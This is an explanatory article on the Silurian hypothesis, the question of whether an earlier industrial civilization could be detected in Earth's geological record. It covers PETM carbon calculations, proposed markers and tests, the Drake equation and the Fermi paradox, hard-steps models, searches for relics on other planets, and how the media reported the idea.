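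Part of the PETM's carbon was probably released in response to the warming. Nelissen, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread terrestrial ecosystem disruption at the onset of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, counted pollen and spores in finely layered mud from the Norwegian margin. They found that ferns replaced conifer forest within 300 years of the start of the isotope drop. In their simulations, halving plant growth moved about 1,400 billion tonnes of carbon from plants and soil into the air and deepened the isotope drop by 1 to 2‰. An industrial trigger, if there was one, could therefore have released much less carbon than the PETM's total.

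The length of the event is harder to attribute to industry. Nelissen and colleagues estimate that isotope values stayed steadily low for 100,000 to 170,000 years. *Constraints on the onset duration of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* (Kirtland Turner, 2018) describes one modelling effort that included a slow leak of carbon over 50,000 years to reproduce this stretch. A few centuries of industrial burning might start such an event, but something else would have to sustain it.

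### How much carbon the isotope drop implies

A simple calculation shows how much carbon each possible source would have had to supply. Let *M* be the carbon already in the ocean and air, and *x* the carbon added. The added carbon has an isotope ratio *d* below that of *M*, and mixing lowers the ratio of the whole by Δ. The light carbon's shortfall, *xd*, must equal the shortfall of the mixture:

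*xd* = (*M* + *x*)Δ, so *x* = *M*Δ/(*d* − Δ)

*Six-fold increase of atmospheric pCO2 during the Permian–Triassic mass extinction* applies the same equation to an older event. For the PETM, a reasonable value of *M* is 39,000 billion tonnes. In *Beyond methane*, Higgins and Schrag (2006) give 40,000 billion tonnes for the present day and estimate that the pool just before the PETM was within 25% of that. They also give isotope ratios of −60‰ for methane, −25‰ for organic carbon and −5‰ for carbon from the mantle. If the original pool was near 0‰, these ratios give *d* directly.

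| Source | *d* (‰) | Carbon needed for a 3‰ drop (billion tonnes) | Carbon needed for a 4‰ drop (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane from microbes | 60 | 2,050 | 2,800 |
| Fossil organic carbon | 25 | 5,300 | 7,400 |
| Volcanic carbon | 5 | 58,500 | 156,000 |

With a pool of 40,000 billion tonnes and a drop of 2.5‰, the formula reproduces Higgins and Schrag's results of about 1,700, 4,500 and 40,000 billion tonnes. These figures are illustrative. Uncertainty about the size of the pool alone could shift them by a quarter. The more acidic ocean also dissolved shells on the seabed, which added ordinary carbon and so raised the amount of light carbon needed to produce the drop.

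A geologist who knows only the size of the drop in the carbon isotope ratio can't tell whether it came from 2,000 billion tonnes of methane, 5,000 billion tonnes of organic carbon, or a mixture of sources. Even proof that the carbon was organic wouldn't show whether industry released it, because coal has about the same isotope ratio whether it burns in a furnace or in a wildfire.

Other evidence narrows the possible carbon sources. Higgins and Schrag calculated that 40,000 billion tonnes of volcanic carbon would have changed ocean chemistry so much that the isotope ratio in shells would have risen instead of falling. Methane alone would have added at most about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air, too little for 6°C of warming. They concluded that the most likely explanation is at least 5,000 billion tonnes of organic carbon. An industry would burn this kind of carbon, but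 natural processes can also release it. They doubted that magma had done so, partly because the rocks it baked had not lost enough carbon. They suggested that a shallow sea had dried out and exposed its organic mud to the air. Later work on mercury and on the earlier carbon release has made magma look more plausible again, at least as a trigger.

Humans have so far released a little over 500 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, about a tenth of the organic carbon in the 3‰ column. Mixed through the whole ocean, that carbon would lower the isotope ratio by only about 0.3‰. The 1‰ drop that scientists measure today is in the air and surface water, which have not yet mixed fully with the deep sea. If we stopped emissions now, our carbon signal would be much weaker than the PETM's.

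### Why speed is a weak test

Burning fossil fuels now releases carbon about 6 to 35 times faster than it was released during the PETM, based on estimates cited by Jiang and colleagues of 0.3 to 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year for the PETM. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide this year, which contains 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon. Deforestation and other land use bring the total to 11.8 billion tonnes of carbon.

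The PETM rates, however, depend on how long the release took. Releasing 5,300 billion tonnes over 5,000 years would average about 1 billion tonnes a year, while releasing it over 500 years would average about the same as our current rate. In Kirtland Turner's review, estimates of how long the start of the event lasted range from 13 years, which most specialists dispute, to more than 20,000 years.

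The earliest estimates, of 6,000 and 11,000 years, relied on two reversals of Earth's magnetic field, one recorded below the isotope drop and one above it. They assumed that mud had built up steadily in between, at 1.23 cm per thousand years. But acidic water dissolved shells as the carbon arrived, so the mud built up more slowly then. Other researchers look for cycles in the sediment that follow the slow wobble of Earth's axis. Each cycle lasts about 21,000 years, so to time anything shorter they also have to assume steady sedimentation.

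Individual shells can also be misleading. In some cores, every shell has either the old isotope ratio or the new one, which makes the change look instant. Kirtland Turner and colleagues simulated how animals mix the mud and how researchers pick shells from it. With five shells per sample, a change that lasted 5,000 years looked instant about half the time.

The layered mud from Norway records time in much finer detail, in layers about a tenth of a millimetre thick that formed during seasonal blooms of microscopic algae. Nelissen and colleagues can't tell whether there were one or two blooms a year, so their timescale could be off by a factor of two. In *New constraints on the duration of the onset of the PETM*, Nelissen, Bats and colleagues (2026) are using layered mud from the same expedition to time the isotope drop itself. They report that existing estimates range from a few hundred to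 several thousand years. At the short end of that range, the PETM's carbon would have arrived about as fast as ours, so the speed of the release can't yet be used to confirm or rule out an industrial cause.

### Other ancient events

At least five smaller hyperthermals followed the PETM in the next six million years, each with lighter carbon, warming and extra sediment from the land. Kirtland Turner notes that the isotope drop in the largest of them was about half the PETM's, and *Greenhouse conditions in lower Eocene coastal wetlands?* reports that the later events did not reach PETM temperatures. Any one of them might resemble a disturbance as large as the one humans are causing, but a repeating natural process explains the whole series more easily than five or more civilizations would.

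Ocean anoxic events also tended to begin with lighter carbon, warming and more metals in the sediment. The isotope ratio then rose again as large amounts of light organic carbon were buried in the seabed. These events lasted far longer than any known industry. The one around 120 Ma lasted about a million years, the one around 93 Ma lasted 800,000 years, and a Jurassic one at 183 Ma lasted about 500,000 years. According to *Assessing the importance of thermogenic degassing from the Karoo Large Igneous Province*, magma was active in the Karoo province of southern Africa throughout the Jurassic event's isotope disturbance.

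The end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, brought warming, wildfires, oxygen-poor seas and a carbon isotope drop of 5–7‰. *Six-fold increase of atmospheric pCO2* uses an initial carbon pool of 66,000 to 82,000 billion tonnes, larger than the PETM's. Even with the lower figure and a 5‰ drop, the formula gives about 15,000 billion tonnes of organic carbon, close to 30 times what people have released from fossil fuels. Nickel also spiked beforehand, which might look like a sign of metalworking. But *Large Igneous Province thermogenic greenhouse gas flux* notes that huge volcanic provinces coincide with the end-Permian extinction and with several anoxic events. This timing does not prove that magma caused them all, but it reduces the need to invoke an unknown industry.

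### Markers that are too specific or too common

A PCB molecule in 50-million-year-old mud would be very hard to explain without industry, but another species might never have made PCBs. Industry in general is more likely to leave lighter carbon, because fossil fuel is such a compact source of energy. But lighter carbon also has natural causes, and an industry that ran on sunlight or rivers might not produce it. Schmidt and Frank conclude that the known unique markers "might not be indicative", while the ones they would expect of any industry "are not sufficient".

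How much a marker should change our minds depends on how probable it is if there was an industry, divided by how probable it is if there wasn't. Suppose, for illustration, that one industry in ten would make PCBs and that the chance of finding them without industry is one in a million. Finding some would then multiply the odds of an industry by 100,000. Finding none would hardly change the odds, because nine industries in ten would not have made any.

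Synthetic chemicals could confirm an industry but not exclude one, whereas carbon isotopes could help to exclude one. If nine industries in ten would burn enough fossil fuel to lower the carbon isotope ratio, a layer with no drop is fairly good evidence against an industry at that time. A layer with a drop is poor evidence for one, especially if there were volcanoes nearby.

### The tests Schmidt and Frank propose

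Schmidt and Frank want more research on which industrial by-products survive in ocean sediment, particularly plastics and long-chain synthetic molecules. There is no point in looking for a chemical in PETM sediment if it lasts only ten thousand years.

Schmidt and Frank also propose re-examining the sediments from known events for unusual elements and compounds. Geologists have already searched many of these layers for signs of asteroid impacts, such as iridium and shocked quartz, but a search for industry might look for other signs. Schmidt told Scientific American that the key is a signature with many factors. Several relatively independent anomalies in the same layer would be more persuasive than changes that all follow from one natural cause.

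Several anomalies in the same layer are much stronger evidence of industry if they are independent. If five independent anomalies each have a one-in-ten chance of appearing naturally in a given layer, the chance of all five appearing is one in 100,000. If warming causes all five, the chance is still about one in ten. Because warming can cause extra clay, lower oxygen and lighter oxygen isotopes in shells, these should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Anomalies found together in deep-sea mud also may not have formed at the same time, since mixing can bring together material from several thousand years.

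Researchers have to correct metal levels for erosion before treating them as evidence of industry, because rivers may wash more of everything into the sea in a warmer, wetter climate. Aluminium, which comes mainly from ordinary clay, provides a baseline. If chromium and aluminium both triple in a layer, faster erosion is enough to explain the change. If chromium rises sixfold while aluminium triples, there is twice as much chromium as faster erosion would explain. Researchers can also compare metals with helium-3, which arrives from space at a fairly steady rate and so shows how quickly the sediment built up.

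An excess of a metal may be natural even after correction. Jiang and colleagues found more vanadium relative to aluminium in their PETM rocks, and attribute it to a shortage of oxygen in the water. More convincing evidence of industry would be an excess of several metals that industry uses but that volcanoes and oxygen-poor water do not usually concentrate together.

Schmidt and Frank would look for a candidate species only after finding an unexplained anomaly. This order is sensible because anyone who started with a favourite species could probably find a strange rock layer of about the right age.

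### Whether the tests could prove the idea wrong

Schmidt and Frank warn that people could fit almost any observation to an imagined civilization, in ways that would be "basically unfalsifiable". They say nobody should propose an industrial cause until there is positive evidence for one, and that a lack of other explanations does not make the hypothesis likely.

The search for synthetic residues meets this standard well, because researchers can name the molecule in advance and agree on what would count as finding it. The search for unusual metals meets it less well. If a team measures 40 elements at 500 levels, it makes 20,000 comparisons, and about 20 of them will pass a one-in-a-thousand threshold by chance. To avoid this, the team would have to choose the metals, the correction for erosion and the size of a meaningful excess before looking. Schmidt and Frank set no such limits, and without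 them the metal search could become the kind of speculation they warn against.

A null result would exclude only particular industries. If chemists showed that PCBs survive for 60 million years and then found none in well-preserved PETM mud from several oceans, they could rule out an industry that released a lot of PCBs at that time, but not one that never made them. Without the survival studies, finding none would be very weak evidence, because any PCBs might have broken down since.

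Deep-sea cores show no sign of the carbon release before the PETM, even though it was large. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it added 1,030 to 1,765 billion tonnes of carbon, two to three times what people have released from fossil fuels. They cite a range of 400 to 1,600 billion tonnes from *Surface ocean warming and acidification driven by rapid carbon release* (Babila, Penman and colleagues, 2022). Geologists know about the release only from ancient land deposits in Wyoming and a handful of shallow-water sites. Jiang and colleagues' simulations suggest that it was too brief for its signal to survive mixing of the sediment by burrowing animals. An industry somewhat larger than ours could presumably go undetected in the same way, so a search limited to deep-sea cores would be a poor test for one.

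Very large releases are easier to exclude. Jiang and colleagues describe the PETM as the largest disruption of the carbon cycle in the Cenozoic, the last 66 million years. If an industry in that time put as much light carbon into the air as was released during the PETM, and about as quickly, it must have caused the PETM itself. But no finding could rule out every possible industry, because someone can always imagine a smaller or cleaner one.

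### Could one industry's collapse fuel the next?

Schmidt and Frank end with a more playful idea. In the blog post that announced the paper, Schmidt asked whether the collapse of one civilization might provide "the seeds (fossil fuels) for the next". Suppose an industry destroys itself by burning fossil fuel and warming the planet. Heavier rain washes nutrients into the sea, where they deplete the water's oxygen, as fertilizer runoff does today. Over millions of years, some of the organic matter that collects on the seabed becomes new fossil fuel.

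Good evidence supports the burial step. *Enhanced marine burial of terrestrial organic carbon through the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* examined molecular remains of plants and soil at five shallow marine sites and found that burial of carbon from the land could rise 10- to 50-fold during the PETM. However, burial alone does not make a useful fuel. Much of the carbon would be thinly scattered through mud, and the richest layers would yield mainly oil and gas. Coal, the fuel that started our own industry, usually forms from peat in swamps, so this process would not replace it.

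A reader of Schmidt's post argued that a new civilization would not begin with deep-sea drilling rigs, so it would have to wait until fuel from the seabed reached shallow ground on land. That could take tens of millions of years, which is still possible within a window of 400 million years.

The cycle would not be evidence for an earlier industry, though. Warming and nutrients lead to the same burial whether the first carbon came from industry or from magma, and Schmidt and Frank accept that the whole sequence may just be part of the natural carbon cycle.

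## What the hypothesis means for the search for other civilizations, and how it was received

Schmidt and Frank published in an astrobiology journal, and their paper begins with what an earlier civilization on Earth would mean for estimates of civilizations elsewhere. The best-known method of making such estimates is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake drew up for a 1961 meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia. It multiplies seven factors to give *N*, the number of civilizations in our galaxy that are releasing detectable signals now:

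*N* = *R* × *fp* × *ne* × *fl* × *fi* × *fc* × *L*

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* | Stars that form in the galaxy each year |
| *fp* | Fraction of those stars with planets |
| *ne* | Average number of planets per star that could support life |
| *fl* | Fraction of those planets where life develops |
| *fi* | Fraction of planets with life where intelligent, civilized life develops |
| *fc* | Fraction of those civilizations that release detectable signs into space |
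| *L* | Average number of years for which they do so |

Astronomers now have good measurements of the first three factors, but the other four are mostly guesswork, much of it based on Earth's history. Schmidt and Frank point out that scientists have argued about how many times life began here, and about whether dolphins count as another case of intelligence, but have commonly assumed that *fc* is exactly 1 for Earth.

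If industry has arisen on Earth more than once, *fc* could be 2 or higher. A fraction can't exceed 1, so *fc* would then have to mean the average number of detectable civilizations that a planet with intelligent life produces over its history.

Suppose the first five factors multiply to 0.01, so that intelligent life appears on one new planet every century. If each of those planets has one industrial civilization that lasts 300 years, *fc* is 1, *L* is 300 and *N* is 3. If each has two such civilizations at different times, *fc* is 2 and *N* is 6. *L* stays at 300 because it is the average lifetime of a single civilization. Raising it to 600 as well would count the second civilization twice and give an *N* of 12.

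Doubling *N* makes little difference when other factors are uncertain by many powers of ten. Together, the two civilizations would have existed for only 600 years out of the last 400 million, so an alien astronomer who looked at Earth at a random moment in that period would have had a 1.5 in a million chance of seeing either one. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) uses a similar measure, the duty cycle, which is the fraction of a civilization's lifespan during which it has active technology. The paper simulates collapse and recovery in ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years and uses the results to derive an effective lifetime for *L*.

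*The Case for Technosignatures* uses the Silurian hypothesis to argue that nobody knows for how much of Earth's past technology existed. If it existed for tens of millions of years, the paper suggests, it could have been present for about 1% of the time that life has. This goes well beyond what Schmidt and Frank's argument supports, because that argument depends on industry being brief. Deep-sea mud accumulates at 3 cm per thousand years, so ten million years of industry would span 300 metres of it, and geologists could hardly miss that unless the industry was very clean.

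### The pessimism line

In *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, Frank and Sullivan (2015) changed the question from how many civilizations exist now to how many have ever existed. This removes *L*, the average lifetime of a technological civilization, from the Drake equation. They assumed that the observable universe has 2 × 10²² stars and one habitable-zone planet for every five stars, which gives 4 × 10²¹ such planets. If each planet has a 2.5 × 10⁻²² chance of ever producing a technological species, the expected number of these species in all of cosmic history is one.

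They also set a stricter limit of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, at which only one rerun of cosmic history in a hundred would produce any technological species. The range between the two limits, roughly 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻²², is the "pessimism line". Anyone who thinks humans are the only technological species ever to exist has to believe that the true chance is about this low or lower. For our galaxy alone, which has about 60 billion such planets, the corresponding figure is one in 60 billion.

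The line of one in 60 billion is a threshold, not an estimate of the actual chance. Nobody has a theory that predicts how likely technology is, so the real number could be far smaller, though one in 60 billion already sounds absurdly pessimistic. Even if the real number is larger, the other civilizations may have died out billions of years ago in galaxies we will never reach.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, try to set a lower limit on *n*, the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe. The chance of at least one civilization is 1 − e^(−*n*). Since we know that at least one exists, ours, they rule out values of *n* that would make this chance less than 5%, which leaves *n* above 0.051. Applying this limit to an earlier set of estimates for the Drake factors cuts the share of cases with *n* below 1 from 26% to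 2.4%.

That step is disputed, because anyone who asks the question must live in a universe with at least one civilization, however rare civilizations are. Baak and Snoek reply that the probability should be judged as it stood before life appeared, just as a run of heads is evidence about a coin even after the coin has landed. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), rejects this kind of limit. It argues that the whole universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, so most regions the size of that part could be empty, and we would necessarily find ourselves in one that isn't.

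This dispute would mostly not apply to an earlier civilization on Earth, because we could exist and ask the question with or without it. Its existence would be better evidence than our own of how often industry arises on a planet like Earth.

### What a positive find would imply

Schmidt and Frank say only that an earlier civilization would have "profound implications", and warn against judging whether an idea is true by its consequences. They don't discuss the question the physicist Enrico Fermi raised over lunch in 1950, when he asked where everybody was, although a find would matter most to that question. A species with even slow starships could cross the galaxy in roughly 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times older than that, yet there is no sign that anyone has come here.

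Finding evidence of an earlier industrial civilization would suggest that life on a planet like Earth can reach industry without great difficulty. Suppose such a planet produces an industrial civilization on average either once in 400 million years or once in 40 billion years. The chance of at least one earlier civilization in the last 400 million years would be about 63% in the first case and 1% in the second, so finding one would multiply the odds in favour of the first case by more than 60.

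Evidence of an earlier civilization on Earth would reveal much less about how common life is. The earlier species would presumably share our ancestry back to the first cells, so the two civilizations would be a single example of life beginning and of complex animals evolving. Those steps could still be so rare that the galaxy has no other civilizations.

The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a galaxy-wide civilization. Finding an industrial civilization on Earth before ours would make the filter less likely to lie between complex animals and industry. It would more likely lie before complex animals or ahead of us, in whatever prevents industrial societies from lasting or spreading to other stars.

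Finding an earlier civilization would also suggest a short *L*, but the evidence would be biased. If an earlier civilization had survived on Earth, we would already know about it, and we might never have evolved. Geologists could therefore discover only civilizations in old rock that had ended or left. A find would prove that civilizations can end or leave, but it couldn't show how often they do. Frank told Scientific American that civilizations like ours may have arisen several times and lasted only 300 years each, in which case "no one would ever see them".

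### Were there hard steps on the way to humans?

The main theoretical reason to expect no earlier civilization is an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's stable life. If evolution usually produced intelligence quickly, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, because it depends on one or more very unlikely "hard steps", and that on the rare planets where it does evolve, it tends to appear late. If there are *n* equally unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. With five steps, the chance that intelligence has evolved by halfway through a planet's habitable period is only one thirty-second of the chance that it has evolved by the end.

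Mills, Macalady and colleagues, including Frank and Wright, question whether any of these steps was hard in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). They consider five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main evidence that each step was improbable is that it appears to have happened only once. But a step may have happened several times and left only one surviving line, or its first success may have blocked later ones. Photosynthetic bacteria, for example, could have outcompeted any newcomers before they had "time to get the biochemistry right".

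Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the environment. People can't live permanently with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88%. Oxygen stabilized near its modern level only 420 to 400 million years ago, so for the first 91% of Earth's history nobody could have smelted metal over a fire. Schmidt and Frank's window for an earlier industrial civilization begins at about the same time.

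Mills and colleagues cite the Silurian hypothesis as a reason to doubt that humans are unique. They note that palaeontologists have given little or no serious attention to whether an earlier industry existed, and argue that its traces might be missing or hard to recognize. This is a fair warning against treating one known industrial civilization as proof that there was only one, but it isn't evidence of a second. Nor is it independent support for the hypothesis, because Frank co-wrote both papers.

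The oxygen explanation also doesn't account for why, as far as anyone knows, only humans and their close relatives have used fire, which has been possible for some 400 million years. Perhaps earlier users vanished, some other condition arrived late, or the last step was fairly hard after all. Mills and colleagues present their model as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have disproved his. An earlier industry would be strong evidence against the last step being hard, but it wouldn't affect the case for the four older candidates.

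### Societies that last may leave the least

Schmidt and Frank describe a paradox in which a civilization should add more to the rock record the longer it lasts, but has to become more sustainable to last, and so leaves less behind each year. Its total mark might therefore stop growing fairly early.

Whether a civilization becomes harder to detect as it becomes more sustainable depends on how clean it gets. Suppose it pollutes at our rate for 300 years and then at 1% of that rate for 100,000 years. The clean period would produce more than three times as much pollution in total, spread through three metres of deep-sea mud. In the simple mixing model used earlier, animals would dilute the 300-year layer to about 9% of its original concentration, while the longer layer would stay at about 1% of that original concentration. A geologist measuring a metal that is always present in mud would probably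 notice only the first layer. For a synthetic molecule with no natural source, the fainter layer might be easier to find because a randomly placed sample is much more likely to hit it. The paradox is therefore strong for carbon and metals, and weaker for substances that nature doesn't make.

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum had already brought a similar idea to the debate about aliens in 2009. They proposed that we see no galactic empires because exponential growth is unsustainable, so civilizations either collapse or stop expanding. In *The Grass of the Universe* (2025), Likavčan develops this proposal and suggests that technology on a lasting planet would eventually merge back into the living world.

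Neilson (2026), in *Decolonizing technosignatures*, applies the concern to telescope searches. Neilson, an astronomer of Mi'kmaw and settler identity, argues that nearly every proposed technosignature is a form of pollution, such as industrial gas, stray light or radio noise, so searches would find only societies that behave like the colonial ones on Earth. Neilson suggests looking for technology that strengthens a planet's natural signs of life, but acknowledges that it isn't obvious how to do so. This is a serious difficulty, because a technology that imitates nature perfectly would explain any failed search.

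### Looking on the Moon and Mars

Wright argued that a species with spaceflight might have left better evidence elsewhere in the solar system, where there is less erosion and usually no plate tectonics. He added that if we find an alien-looking object there, an ancient species from Earth, Mars or Venus might be more likely to have made it than interstellar visitors. The planets are at least 100,000 times closer than the nearest star, and Earth is known to have complex life.

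| Place | What would destroy old objects | Wright's view of the prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and asteroids | Small and large impacts, over millions of years | Good below the surface |
| Mars | Wind and dust | Good for large things that dust has buried |
| Venus | Possible renewal of the entire surface | Everything may be gone |
| Icy moons | Renewal of the surface | Poor for very old objects |
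| Open space near the Sun | Collisions, unstable orbits, the pressure of sunlight | Poor for most objects |
| Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune | Collisions | Some objects might survive |

Mars had surface water about 3.8 billion years ago, and some models suggest that Venus was habitable until about 700 million years ago. Schmidt and Frank imagine future crews drilling into both planets. Schmidt told the University of Rochester that studying Earth's industrial layer helps scientists think about what to look for there.

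An industrial civilization that collapsed before it could reach the Moon would have left nothing there. Humans first landed an object on the Moon in 1959, more than two centuries after their industry began.

Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, propose starting cheaply, by having software search pictures that spacecraft have already taken. One NASA orbiter has sent back more than two million images of the Moon, and the best pictures from another show details as small as 30 cm across on Mars. One kind of program would look for anything unusual. An earlier program of this kind picked out the Apollo 17 lander, as well as fresh craters and volcanic pits. Another kind would be trained on satellite images of old structures on Earth, such as Inca terraces and the Ziggurat of Ur.

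Both tests are easier than finding a relic of the kind Wright describes, which might be millions of years old and underground. The Apollo lander is about half a century old, and the ziggurat is thousands of years old. Henrique and colleagues suggest using ground-penetrating radar to look for buried structures. They report that nobody has found even a candidate relic, or calculated how much of any surface the existing images rule out as sites for relics.

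### Essays, fiction and headlines

Frank brought the idea to a wide audience in April 2018 with an essay for The Atlantic, *Was There a Civilization on Earth Before Humans?*, which opens by describing how Schmidt took only five minutes to "out-speculate" him. Schmidt also wrote a short story, "Under the Sun", about what might happen if scientists found signs of such a civilization. He explained on the blog that the idea was too intriguing to confine to a journal article, and that Carl Sagan and Fred Hoyle had set a precedent for scientists who write fiction. Motherboard published the story, and its editors described it as partly about the process of publishing research. Several blog readers enjoyed it, though some found its two timelines confusing. One reader called the whole project a disgrace to NASA because it did nothing to help the climate.

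Wright told Scientific American that it was amazing nobody had worked all this out before. He also predicted that people would read the paper as "Astronomers Say Silurians Might Have Existed", even though it starts from the premise that there is no evidence that they did.

The prediction was accurate. Motherboard ran its report under the headline *A New Study Suggests There Could Have Been Intelligent Life on Earth Before Humans*. The Express asked whether a "pre-human species" had caused prehistoric global warming, and credited Schmidt and Frank with discovering the PETM, which geologists had described in 1991. When a reader posted the article on the blog, Schmidt replied that he didn't consider the Express a reliable source.

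The most misleading example came much later, from IFLScience. The headline of Felton (2025), *The Silurian Hypothesis Suggests An Advanced Civilization Lived On Earth Before Humans*, contradicts the article itself, which correctly explains that the paper argues no such thing. The article also mistakenly places both scientists at the University of Cambridge, probably because Cambridge University Press publishes the journal. Centauri Dreams' *Civilization Before Homo Sapiens?* (2018) and a later article in Nautilus were more careful and presented the idea as a question. An essay in The Paris Review calls the idea a favourite conspiracy theory, in which the Earth itself holds the secret.

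### What researchers have done with it

Astronomers have used the idea more than geologists have, mostly as a caveat. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* mentions in a footnote that lost civilizations are plausible over millions of years. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) calls the hypothesis a more speculative possibility and says further study of Earth's geology could constrain it.

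In 2024 Tim Lomas, Brendan Case and Michael Masters took the Silurian hypothesis in a different direction. In *The Cryptoterrestrial Hypothesis*, they asked scientists to consider that hidden intelligences on Earth might explain some UFO sightings. The Silurian hypothesis offers this idea very little support. Schmidt and Frank explain how a civilization that was brief and ended long ago could escape notice, and neither condition applies to one that still exists.

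Vidal and colleagues give the hypothesis a more conventional place in their May 2026 review of technosignatures. They raise it near the start, in the section on Earth, as a question to settle before looking for traces of alien visitors. They propose the term "shadow technosphere" for unrecognized technology on Earth, and suggest measuring isotopes in any suspicious object to see whether it formed in our solar system. They also suggest more things to look for, including iodine-129 from nuclear explosions, manufactured nanomaterials and signs of industry near mass extinctions.

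The review suggests that a search for signs of extraterrestrial visitors concentrate on times when another star passed close to the Sun. Such passes happen about every 100,000 years by the review's own figures, or some 4,000 times in the last 400 million years, so focusing on them would hardly narrow a search of old rocks.

Nobody seems to have tried any of these proposals yet. Paddison reported in July 2026 that nobody appeared to have taken up Schmidt and Frank's call for a deeper investigation, and there seems to be no published search of ancient sediment for industrial residues. The closest studies had other aims. They include the plastic burial test by Kefela and colleagues and the search by Koll and colleagues for curium-247 that came from space.
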